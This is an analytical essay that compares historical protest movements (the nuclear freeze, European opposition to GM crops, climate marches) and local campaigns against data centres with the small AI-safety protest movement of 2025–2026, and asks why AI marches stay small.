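The freeze campaign was weaker in the South, where state and city laws made it hard to hold popular votes and many people worked for the armed forces or their suppliers. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt made the best-known comparison of such differences in political opportunity. His *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compares opposition to nuclear power in four democracies.

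Kitschelt classified each country by how easily critics could get a hearing and how effectively the government could carry out its policies.

| Country | Access for critics | Government's power to carry out policy | Main forms of opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Party politics and a national referendum in 1980 |
| United States | Open | Weak | Licensing hearings, lawsuits and ballot measures |
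| France | Closed | Strong | Occupations of building sites and clashes with police |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Occupations and clashes, alongside lawsuits |

Opponents of nuclear power mostly worked through official channels where governments let critics in, and turned to confrontation where they were shut out. A country's need for energy explains less. Germany imported 58 per cent of its fuel and France 75 per cent, and both planned large nuclear programmes, but Resources reports that the debate went very differently in the two countries.

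Access may also affect how many people take part. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004) summarises a study of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland by Hanspeter Kriesi and colleagues. The Swiss had by far the highest participation per head, mostly through conventional politics and joining organisations. They also used milder tactics than the French, who had the lowest participation. However, an earlier study of American cities found that riots in the late 1960s were most likely where city governments were partly open. People with good access had no need to riot, and those with none expected repression.

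Kitschelt had only one country in each of his four categories, so any other difference between the countries could explain the pattern just as well. Dieter Rucht compared three of the same countries in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990) and found the idea of political opportunity too simple to account for the variety of protest. Goodwin and Jasper complain in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine* that scholars have stretched the idea to cover almost anything. Meyer lists eleven studies that tested it against other explanations. Five supported it, four did not and two gave mixed results.

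In Meyer's account, nuclear campaigners turn to the public once they lose influence over policy, which implies that protest grows when it is least likely to succeed. Meyer thinks this pattern is typical of well-connected, mostly middle-class causes. Groups that have always been excluded may need some encouragement from the government before they risk protesting.

The campaign against extinction from AI began among well-connected experts, so it belongs with the first kind. Some of its members turned to the public after President Trump cancelled his predecessor's AI safety rules in 2025, but the crowds stayed small, so losing influence isn't enough to produce mass protest.

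### Why Europeans protested against modified crops and Americans didn't

Genetically modified crops reached Europe and the United States at about the same time but met very different receptions. Protests spread across Europe from the mid-1990s, and in 1999 several governments said they would block all new approvals. By the end of that year, about 60 per cent of the food in American grocery shops came from modified crops, with little sign of a consumer backlash, according to the political scientist David Vogel in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*.

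Americans weren't enthusiastic about genetically modified food. In a January 1999 poll, 81 per cent wanted it to carry compulsory labels. The Institute for Social Ecology, which opposed the technology, complained that there had been only a few high-profile protests even though surveys showed overwhelming scepticism. AI campaigners today have much the same problem turning scepticism into protest.

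One explanation is that only a third of Americans knew in August 1999 that supermarkets sold modified food. Another is the scandal over BSE, or mad cow disease. In March 1996, a few months before the first shipments of modified soya arrived, the British government admitted that infected beef had probably killed people. Europeans had just learned not to trust official assurances about food. Just Food reports that Vogel and his colleague Diahanna Lynch call this a "political window" with no American equivalent.

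They also argue that European politicians had less money and fewer jobs at stake when they opposed biotechnology companies, which employed about 153,000 people in the United States and 39,000 in the European Union. Schurman, in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, attributes the European campaign's success mainly to the structure of the food industry. Supermarkets compete for the same shoppers, and after the British chain Iceland removed genetically modified ingredients from its own brands in 1998, its rivals soon followed. Kreibohm (2013) credits a combination of public opinion, interest groups and political institutions.

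Vogel shows that American rules on health and the environment were generally stricter than European ones from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. In 1989, the United States became the only country to ban Alar, a chemical used on apples, on weak evidence that it caused cancer. This history fits poorly with the popular idea that Europeans are simply more cautious than Americans.

With only two regions to compare, nobody can say how much each remaining explanation contributed. Lack of awareness can't explain the small AI marches, since nearly everyone has heard of AI. US regulation of genetically modified food may be more relevant. Officials decided in private meetings that existing laws were enough, so opponents had no new law to fight, whereas British shoppers could ask a supermarket to change what it sold and see the change.

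### What AI campaigns are asking for

AI protest groups make at least four demands. The table summarises each in one sentence and shows who would have to agree to it.

| Demand | Who makes it | In a sentence | Who could grant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | Stop the AI Race | Promise to stop if all your rivals stop | The heads of a few AI companies |
| Treaty | PauseAI and the organisers of the Washington pledge | Countries should agree to halt the most dangerous AI | Governments, above all those of the United States and China |
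| Citizens' assemblies | Pull the Plug | Ordinary people chosen by lot should decide how AI develops | A national parliament |
| Outright ban | Stop AI | Nobody should build AI that matches or exceeds humans | National parliaments, each only for its own country |

A supporter could explain any of these demands in a short doorstep conversation. Only the conditional pause names individuals who could agree to it immediately. It is also easy to promise, since each party would have to stop only if all the others did. The novelist Sloan wrote that he would not have been drawn to a march against AI in general, but joined the one in San Francisco because its demand was clear and somebody could meet it.

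Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has indicated that he would support a pause in AI development if others joined. The Anthropic Institute, a research body at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that the company would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. If Meyer is right that partial concessions calm people, easy promises like these could weaken the campaign without slowing any company down.

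The demand for an AI treaty most resembles the nuclear freeze, which also needed two rival powers to agree. But by 1982 the United States and the Soviet Union had been signing arms agreements for nearly twenty years, and each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Countries have no comparable record of agreements limiting AI, and the Anthropic Institute accepts that someone still has to develop a way to check that everyone has stopped.

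A citizens' assembly is the demand that takes the most explaining, and supporters can't tell from it what would happen to AI. House of Commons committees commissioned one on climate change in 2019, but ministers were free to ignore its advice. Pull the Plug wants its assemblies to be legally binding. Transformer notes that earlier movements have often made this demand and rarely got far with it. The demand's advantage is that people who disagree about AI can all support it.

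London's marches grew faster than San Francisco's, even though London's demands were more mixed. London has about ten times as many people, so the comparison is rough, but a clear demand alone wasn't enough to bring people out.

AI campaigners mostly lack an equivalent of the Vermont town meeting, where supporters can win a vote in their own community. A council could pass a resolution supporting an AI treaty just as easily as one supporting a nuclear freeze. In Pittsburgh, a small coalition formed in 2026 to campaign for a treaty between the United States and China. Its members include a student Democratic group and two trade unions with about 1,000 members each. This kind of organising is much closer to how the freeze campaign grew.

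### Marching with people you disagree with

The London march of February 2026 brought together people who feared extinction, illustrators and environmentalists. Outside Meta's office, the crowd shouted that it didn't trust technology companies with jobs, data or children. One speaker, the academic Rachael Kent, had won a court case over Apple's prices and barely mentioned AI. A musician named Andy told Transformer that he wanted a licensing system that would allow only worthwhile uses of AI.

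Some of the people most worried about extinction felt out of place. One first-time protester, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but otherwise likes AI, found most of the speeches foolish and thought the event had turned into a general left-wing protest against big technology companies. In the discussion afterwards, three people at this protester's table worried mainly about extinction and three about other things. Another table reported that the only thing everyone there agreed on was that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. The protester would consider going to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one that PauseAI organised with a group the protester disliked.

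A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the joint march had drawn more people and diluted the message very little. The volunteer argued that people who worry about losing control of their work or data can come to worry about losing control of AI altogether.

PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug each drew a crowd when they marched separately later in the year, but that doesn't settle the argument. If different people came to each march, a joint one might have been considerably larger than either.

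Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes an interview in which Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, gave another reason for small crowds. She said people who really understand the danger from AI "tend to not like protesting". If that is true, the movement has to recruit people with other concerns, including some people its founders won't like.

### Leicht's case against a mass movement

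In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the commentator Anton Leicht argues that this recruitment would go badly wrong. He notes that most public support for regulating AI has little to do with extinction, so a large movement would have to appeal to concerns about jobs, the environment and big companies. Those concerns are easier to turn into popular policies than extinction is, so they would gradually take over the movement.

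His other main point is that useful safety policies keep changing because the technology does. A demand to stop at the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would be unworkable now. Experts can drop an outdated proposal, but members of a movement are likely to see doing so as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but AI campaigners have no comparable measure of progress.

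Leicht also fears that a movement with rich backers would make genuine public concern look fake. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, and he thinks this was because senators believed the opposition was spontaneous. He would prefer many small organisations, each with its own issue, such as young people's safety or artists' copyright.

The freeze campaign partly supports his second point, since a demand about weapons was a poor answer to Reagan's plan for a missile shield, but it counts against his first. Churches, trade unions, nurses and school administrators all supported the freeze for their own reasons, yet it remained the campaign's central demand. They could work together because they had agreed on one sentence at the start.

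Leicht's example of a successful single demand is Brexit, whose supporters disagreed about a great deal and, he says, could not be moved on to another cause. But Nigel Farage has since gathered many of the same voters around immigration in a new party, Reform UK. That suggests a movement can change its demands and keep its followers, though not that the new demands will be sensible.

John Sherman, a television producer turned AI campaigner, objected on principle, saying that no small group of experts had the right to decide who should hear about a danger to everybody's children. Leicht answered that he opposed only professionals setting out to build a movement, not people joining in.

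Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI's American branch, says the group welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its remedy. That rule makes it hard for new members to replace the demand, but people who want something else will stay away. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks specialists underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. She thinks the climate movement can include so many kinds of group because they all want to slow and reverse global warming. She wonders whether people worried about AI could ever settle on one aim, and suggests their organisations start by meeting regularly.

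The demand for a pause may stay relevant for longer than Leicht allows. A limit tied to a particular model goes out of date, but "stop if the others stop" applies however capable the latest model is. It is unclear whether a pause would satisfy people who joined to defend their jobs, since companies could keep replacing workers with the AI systems they already have.

### When an issue belongs to one party

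De Simone, who used to work on environmental policy, is more worried that AI will divide American parties as climate change has. In Gallup polls analysed by the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright, roughly half of both Democrats and Republicans said in 1997 that global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats and two-fifths of Republicans said so. In 2009 eight House Republicans voted for a bill to limit emissions, but none voted for the climate subsidies of 2022.

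Climate campaigners lost half of their potential allies to the party divide, but people still protested. About 200,000 marched in Washington in April 2017, on President Trump's hundredth day in office. A hostile president gave them a reason to march, as Reagan had for protesters against nuclear weapons. A party divide may therefore raise turnout among one side's voters while making it harder to win over the other side or pass lasting laws.

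AI has not yet divided the parties in this way. The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon prominently opposed the ban on state AI laws. But the organisations that joined Irreplaceable's walkout, such as the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, lean heavily to the left. Supporters of Trump's AI policy also already describe conservative critics of AI as fronts for the left.

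Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, though Trump can still veto their bills. Meyer's account suggests that campaigners with allies in Congress will lobby more and march less. But in the 1960s and 1970s, attention from Congress encouraged the civil rights and women's movements by making their complaints seem legitimate. Either could happen with AI. Experts worried about extinction may settle for hearings, while workers who have never had much influence over AI may take hearings as a sign that protest is worthwhile.

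### Does a radical wing help?

Protesters who block roads or break the law can make moderate groups look reasonable, or they can damage the whole movement's reputation. Researchers call this the radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested it by describing imaginary climate and animal rights movements to Americans. People supported a moderate group more when they read that another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but radical aims did not have this effect.

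Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory by surveying the same British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. The study had no comparison group that had missed the news, so other events that week may have contributed. Two of the researchers also worked at Social Change Lab, whose founder had been active in Extinction Rebellion.

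However, people often see a report about just one protest, with no second group for comparison. In *Do Words Matter?*, Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) gave 1,907 British adults a short news report about either a moderate or a radical climate protest, written in neutral or critical language. Participants then decided whether to give a climate charity some of the money they had just earned by counting zeros. After neutral reports, people tended to find radical tactics less acceptable and less effective than moderate ones, and those who did gave less. Donations were slightly lower after critical reports, but that difference could be due to chance.

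These results are compatible if radicals help moderates only when the public can tell them apart. Leicht doubts that the public could do so for AI, where the groups are small and may share funders. The groups also share people, since the activists who left to use civil disobedience had met through PauseAI. Moderate groups try to keep their distance from radicals. In November 2025, OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown after a threat that police linked to a Stop AI activist, and both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned violence.

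In 2026 somebody attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Simpson and colleagues' experiments might suggest that moderate campaigners would look better by comparison, but none of these studies counted marchers. An attack by somebody else may improve people's opinion of PauseAI and still make them feel less safe at its next protest. The largest nuclear and climate marches relied on churchgoers, families and schoolchildren, who probably would not have come if they had expected violence.

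## Why has opposition to data centres outgrown protest against AI itself?

Opponents of data centres have won local votes comparable to the Vermont town meetings that backed the nuclear freeze, while AI campaigners have little to match them. Data centres are warehouses of computers, and technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new ones to train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states voted on local measures about data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 measures for the election website Ballotpedia, and the side that wanted limits won 40.

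### How large is the opposition?

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, keeps the most widely quoted count of local opposition in the United States.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Local groups | States with a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years covered by the first report | – | $64 billion | 142 | 24 |
| 2025 | at least 48 | $156 billion | 396 | 42 |
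| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | 833 | 49 |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 | 49 |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. The rest come from its later reports, including *Q1 2026* (2026), and from coverage in Fortune (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The number of groups doubled in one winter and then hardly changed, either because growth slowed sharply or because the winter increase came from counting existing groups for the first time. 10a Labs sells the detailed version of its reports, so it benefits if the opposition looks important, but it did publish the lower figures for the spring.

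A data centre reported as blocked may still be built. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the land for Project Blue, a huge data centre that needed city water. AZ Luminaria (2025) noted at the time that the developer could build outside the city limits. By December the developer planned to break ground there the following month, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025).

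Polls show that opposition to data centres extends far beyond the places that have organised against them. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, from March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their area, 48 per cent of them strongly, while 53 per cent would oppose a nuclear plant. Opposition to a nuclear plant has never passed 63 per cent in Gallup's polls, but Gallup first asked in 2001, so we can't compare opposition to data centres now with opposition to nuclear plants in the years just after the Three Mile Island accident.

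Opposition also seems to be rising. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that the share of Americans against a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28 per cent in January to half in October.

Opposition to data centres has outgrown AI protest in the number of places, votes and signatures. One online petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, about five times as many as the 2025 statement against superintelligence had by the end of that year. The gatherings, however, are often no bigger than AI marches. More than 100 groups protested in 15 European countries on 6 and 7 November, according to Infobae's *Más de 100 grupos protestaron en 15 países de Europa* (2026). On the first day, more than 100 activists occupied a Microsoft building site in Amsterdam, and the police reportedly detained between 150 and 200 people (Mint's *Microsoft's $1 billion Amsterdam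 data centre project faces protests*).

### Claims about the November votes

Voters strongly favoured restricting data centres, but several widely shared claims about the elections exaggerate the result. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that 77 per cent of voters rejected data centres and that every measure but one banned them or halted all planned projects. The pollster Alex Lundry counted 47 measures, six more than Ballotpedia. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) gives 77 per cent as the winning share in the typical measure, while 73 per cent of the roughly 260,000 votes cast favoured restrictions.

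Only five of the measures on Ballotpedia's list were complete bans. Twelve were partial bans and three were six-month pauses. Most of the others concerned zoning or particular sites, or only asked for residents' opinions. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) has a headline saying that all ten states voted for a ban, but no state held a statewide vote on one. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) counts 11 outright bans in Ohio, but eight have exceptions or apply only to large data centres.

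The votes also came from places that were likely to vote against data centres. Residents put more than half of the measures on the ballot by collecting signatures. The opponents' 40 wins in 41 votes are therefore better evidence of how towns vote once opponents have organised than of how an average town would vote.

### How Monterey Park stopped a data centre

In 2024 Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people east of Los Angeles, cleared the way for the Australian company HMC StatCap to build a data centre of about 250,000 square feet. Yun Wang, a resident, told KQED that many residents heard nothing about it for a year.

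Late in 2025 a couple, Balian and Chu, went to a public hearing on the project and found the council chamber empty. According to Resilience, they took the news to San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action, a local activist group formed in 2020. The group backed a new campaign, No Data Center Monterey Park, and called a community meeting without involving the city or the developer. Volunteers held dozens of teach-ins, knocked on doors and collected thousands of signatures. Steven Kung, who lived about 1,300 feet from the site, told LAist that he learned of the plan when his husband showed him one of the group's social media posts.

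The campaign argued that the data centre would triple the city's energy use, raise bills and lower home values. On 21 January 2026 hundreds of residents came to City Hall, according to the campaign's petition on Action Network. After more than five hours of public comment, the council stopped all data centre projects for 45 days. If 200 people came, that was one resident in 300. The biggest AI march, in London, drew 1,000 people, at most about one in 9,000 of the city's residents.

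Two weeks later a lawyer for the developer threatened to sue, but the council still voted unanimously to draft a ban for the ballot (Streetsblog LA's *Monterey Park to Draft Ballot Measure Banning Data Centers* (2026)). It approved the wording on 4 March, two days before the deadline for the June ballot. Only voters could amend the land-use part of the city's plan (City of Monterey Park's *Response to March 5, 2026 Correspondence Regarding Citywide Data Center Prohibition* (2026)).

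The developer had withdrawn by mid-April. In L.A. TACO's *How to Stop A Data Center in Your Backyard* (2026), organiser Andrew Yip credited the group's "existing network of volunteers". On 2 June, 88 per cent of voters backed a permanent ban, according to an advocacy group's list in FXBG Advance's *AI Data Centers*.

### What a march on an AI company lacks

On 17 September 2026, Stop the AI Race marched from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's offices and then to San Francisco's City Hall. Africanews reported that the marchers asked the mayor and the city's supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the crowd at about two dozen. City officials could declare an emergency, but they couldn't stop a company from training a model.

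Monterey Park's council could refuse the data centre, and its members needed residents' votes. Each meeting had a set date and a decision on the agenda, so residents knew when their absence might matter. The site was known, and neighbours could estimate how the data centre would affect their bills and the price of their homes.

The small scale of a local fight also weakens the free-rider problem. Suppose a data centre would cut the value of a house by £10,000, and each extra person at the meeting raises the chance of a refusal by one in a thousand. The owner gains an expected £10 by going. She may still value her evening at more than that, but £10 is 2,000 times the half-penny a marcher could expect in the earlier example.

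The November results suggest that opposition is stronger when voters have a specific project to oppose. Votes on particular projects went 79 per cent against data centres on average, according to Lundry. Measures that set up a general procedure, such as a public vote on any big development, averaged 51 per cent. In a New Jersey poll that Lundry cites, voters split evenly on data centres nationally, but 65 per cent opposed one in their own town.

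But most of these advantages already existed when Balian and Chu found the chamber empty. The site, the likely costs and the council's power to refuse were the same in January, when hundreds came. The difference was that an existing group had told people and asked them to come. The same thing happened in Pittsburg, a city near San Francisco, where the council approved a data centre in 2024 but opposition grew only in recent months. Amhari Perkins began a petition in June after learning that the building would stand near her daughter's school (KQED). Tucson's opponents could also draw on earlier local campaigns, including one against a new jail (AZ Luminaria).

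### Places where nobody protested

Stories like Monterey Park's can mislead, because reporters and scholars rarely visit towns that accept a project quietly. The sociologists Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet tried to correct for this in *Putting Social Movements in Their Place* (2012). They chose 20 American communities facing proposals for large energy projects, such as gas terminals and power plants, without regard to whether anyone had protested.

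Rachel Wright and Boudet reported in a companion paper the same year that a movement emerged in only ten of the 20 communities, even though all of them faced a local project with a deadline. The danger of the project didn't explain the difference well. Communities were less likely to object if they already had a similar industry or were short of work, and opponents needed the capacity to organise as well as a reason to.

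Twenty cases are too few to separate several causes with confidence, and all the projects date from before AI became a public worry. Still, the study is a useful check on Data Center Watch, a tracker that looks for opposition and so finds the places that have it. As a rough comparison, the 45 projects that met resistance in the spring of 2026 were more than half of the large ones the tracker began following in that period. It probably picks up disputed projects sooner than others, so the true share may be lower.

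Economic need may also divide towns over data centres. Among the minority of Americans who told Gallup they would welcome one nearby, 55 per cent cited jobs.

### Did fights over nuclear sites spread?

Local campaigns against nuclear plants sometimes grew into national movements. In 1973 the government of Baden-Württemberg, in south-west Germany, chose the village of Wyhl on the Rhine for a reactor. Winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would spoil their grapes. In a village vote, 55 per cent backed selling the land, so much of the opposition came from the surrounding area. Campaigners from that area had just occupied the site of a planned lead factory across the river in France, and in February 1975 they occupied the Wyhl site too. When the police cleared them out, about 28,000 people retook the site. The occupation lasted about eight months, and the utility never built the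 plant.

In *Greening Democracy* (2017), the historian Stephen Milder traces protests elsewhere in West Germany, and the Green party that entered the national parliament in 1983, back to these villages. People who had first worried about grapes went on to question who made decisions about energy.

American campaigners borrowed the idea. In the spring of 1977 the Clamshell Alliance occupied the site of the planned nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and the police arrested more than 1,400 people. The alliance split after its leaders agreed to a legal rally instead of another occupation in 1978, and one of the two planned reactors began operating in 1990. But campaigners in other states copied its methods. In California, some opponents of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant helped blockade the Livermore weapons laboratory in the early 1980s, as Barbara Epstein describes in *Political Protest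 and Cultural Revolution* (1991).

The fights at Wyhl and Seabrook could spread because activists took their skills and contacts with them, and because the government and industry were building similar plants elsewhere. Other events, including Three Mile Island and the new missiles, also helped. But these two fights are famous because they spread, so looking only at them repeats the mistake McAdam and Boudet warned against. Boudet's study of gas terminals found that opposition moved from "not in my backyard" to "not in anyone's backyard" in some regions but not in others.

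### Workers with a contract to defend

Strikes over AI have some of the same advantages as local campaigns against data centres. The Writers Guild of America, the Hollywood screenwriters' union, had a deadline because its contract expired on 1 May 2023. Its members already knew one another, and the studios could grant their demands.

The guild wanted to stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from training AI on writers' work. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings to discuss technology. The writers began a 148-day strike the next day. The guild could discipline members who kept working for the studios, an example of what Olson calls a selective incentive.

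Under the agreement that ended the strike, studios could not treat AI as a writer or force writers to use it, and had to tell them when material came from AI. Writers could still use AI if the studio agreed, and the agreement did not settle the dispute over AI training. The strike was also about streaming pay and the number of writers on each show, so we can't tell how many writers would have struck over AI alone.

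The video game performers' strike of 2024 and 2025 is a clearer case, because AI was the main issue, but only about 2,500 people worked under the contract. In October 2024, a much larger group of about 45,000 dockworkers stopped work at American ports for three days over pay and automation. They objected mostly to automated cranes and other port machinery, so their strike is weak evidence about AI.

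These workers wanted control over how employers used machines in their jobs, much as residents want control over what companies build near their homes. None of the workers demanded a halt to AI development.

### Do local fights feed concern about advanced AI?

Lundry thinks opposition to data centres mostly stays local, and calls the 2026 midterms an affordability election in which data centres were the part voters could see. Unlike grocery prices, a building that people expect to raise their electricity bills is something a town can vote down. In an October survey that Lundry cites, 23 per cent of voters named higher bills as their main worry about data centres, and 15 per cent named harm from AI. Only 3 per cent called data centres the most important issue in their vote. OpenAI paid for the survey and has an interest in showing that voters aren't angry about AI.

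Other polls seem to show much more interest. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Much of the gap comes from the wording. In the survey that OpenAI paid for, random halves of the sample answered different versions of a question. Asked how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them, 57 per cent answered "a lot" or "some". In the version that first let people say there had been no influence, the figure was 33 per cent. Data centres had low salience by one measure and drew considerable interest by another, yet the local votes were landslides, so an issue can bring people to a council meeting without topping the national list.

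One argument for a wider effect is that only 8 per cent of opponents live near a data centre, according to Fortune, so many must be objecting to something more general. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who think AI does more harm than good also tend to oppose data centres. But that could be because people who already dislike AI also dislike its buildings, in which case concern about AI would be causing the fights rather than resulting from them. In an August survey cited in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 13 per cent of Americans gave distrust of AI and its industry as a reason, compared with 28 per cent who mentioned the environment.

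Campaigners are making international connections. *It's not just the U.S., the movement against data centers is global* (Sherlock, 2026) describes a protester in Zaragoza, Spain, who joined because of the opposition in the United States. Spanish groups copied British activists by raising money online for legal bills, and an organiser described links with campaigns in Africa and Australia. Methods spread from Wyhl to Seabrook in a similar way. *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* (Turki, 2026) reports that the European groups that protested in November also agreed on a single demand, a moratorium on large new data centres.

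That demand resembles a call to pause AI but has a different aim. Infobae reports that the campaign wants building to stop until governments have dealt with the social and environmental problems. A company could meet those conditions with clean power and less water, and train any model it liked. Enough refusals might slow AI down by making computing power scarcer, though a developer turned away from one town can try the next.

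Protesters on Pull the Plug's London march of 5 December called for both tighter regulation of AI and a pause in building data centres. The march drew no more people than one PauseAI UK had led two weeks earlier, which was not mainly about data centres. Local campaigns against data centres have so far given the AI protest movement allies and some experienced organisers, but not large numbers of protesters.
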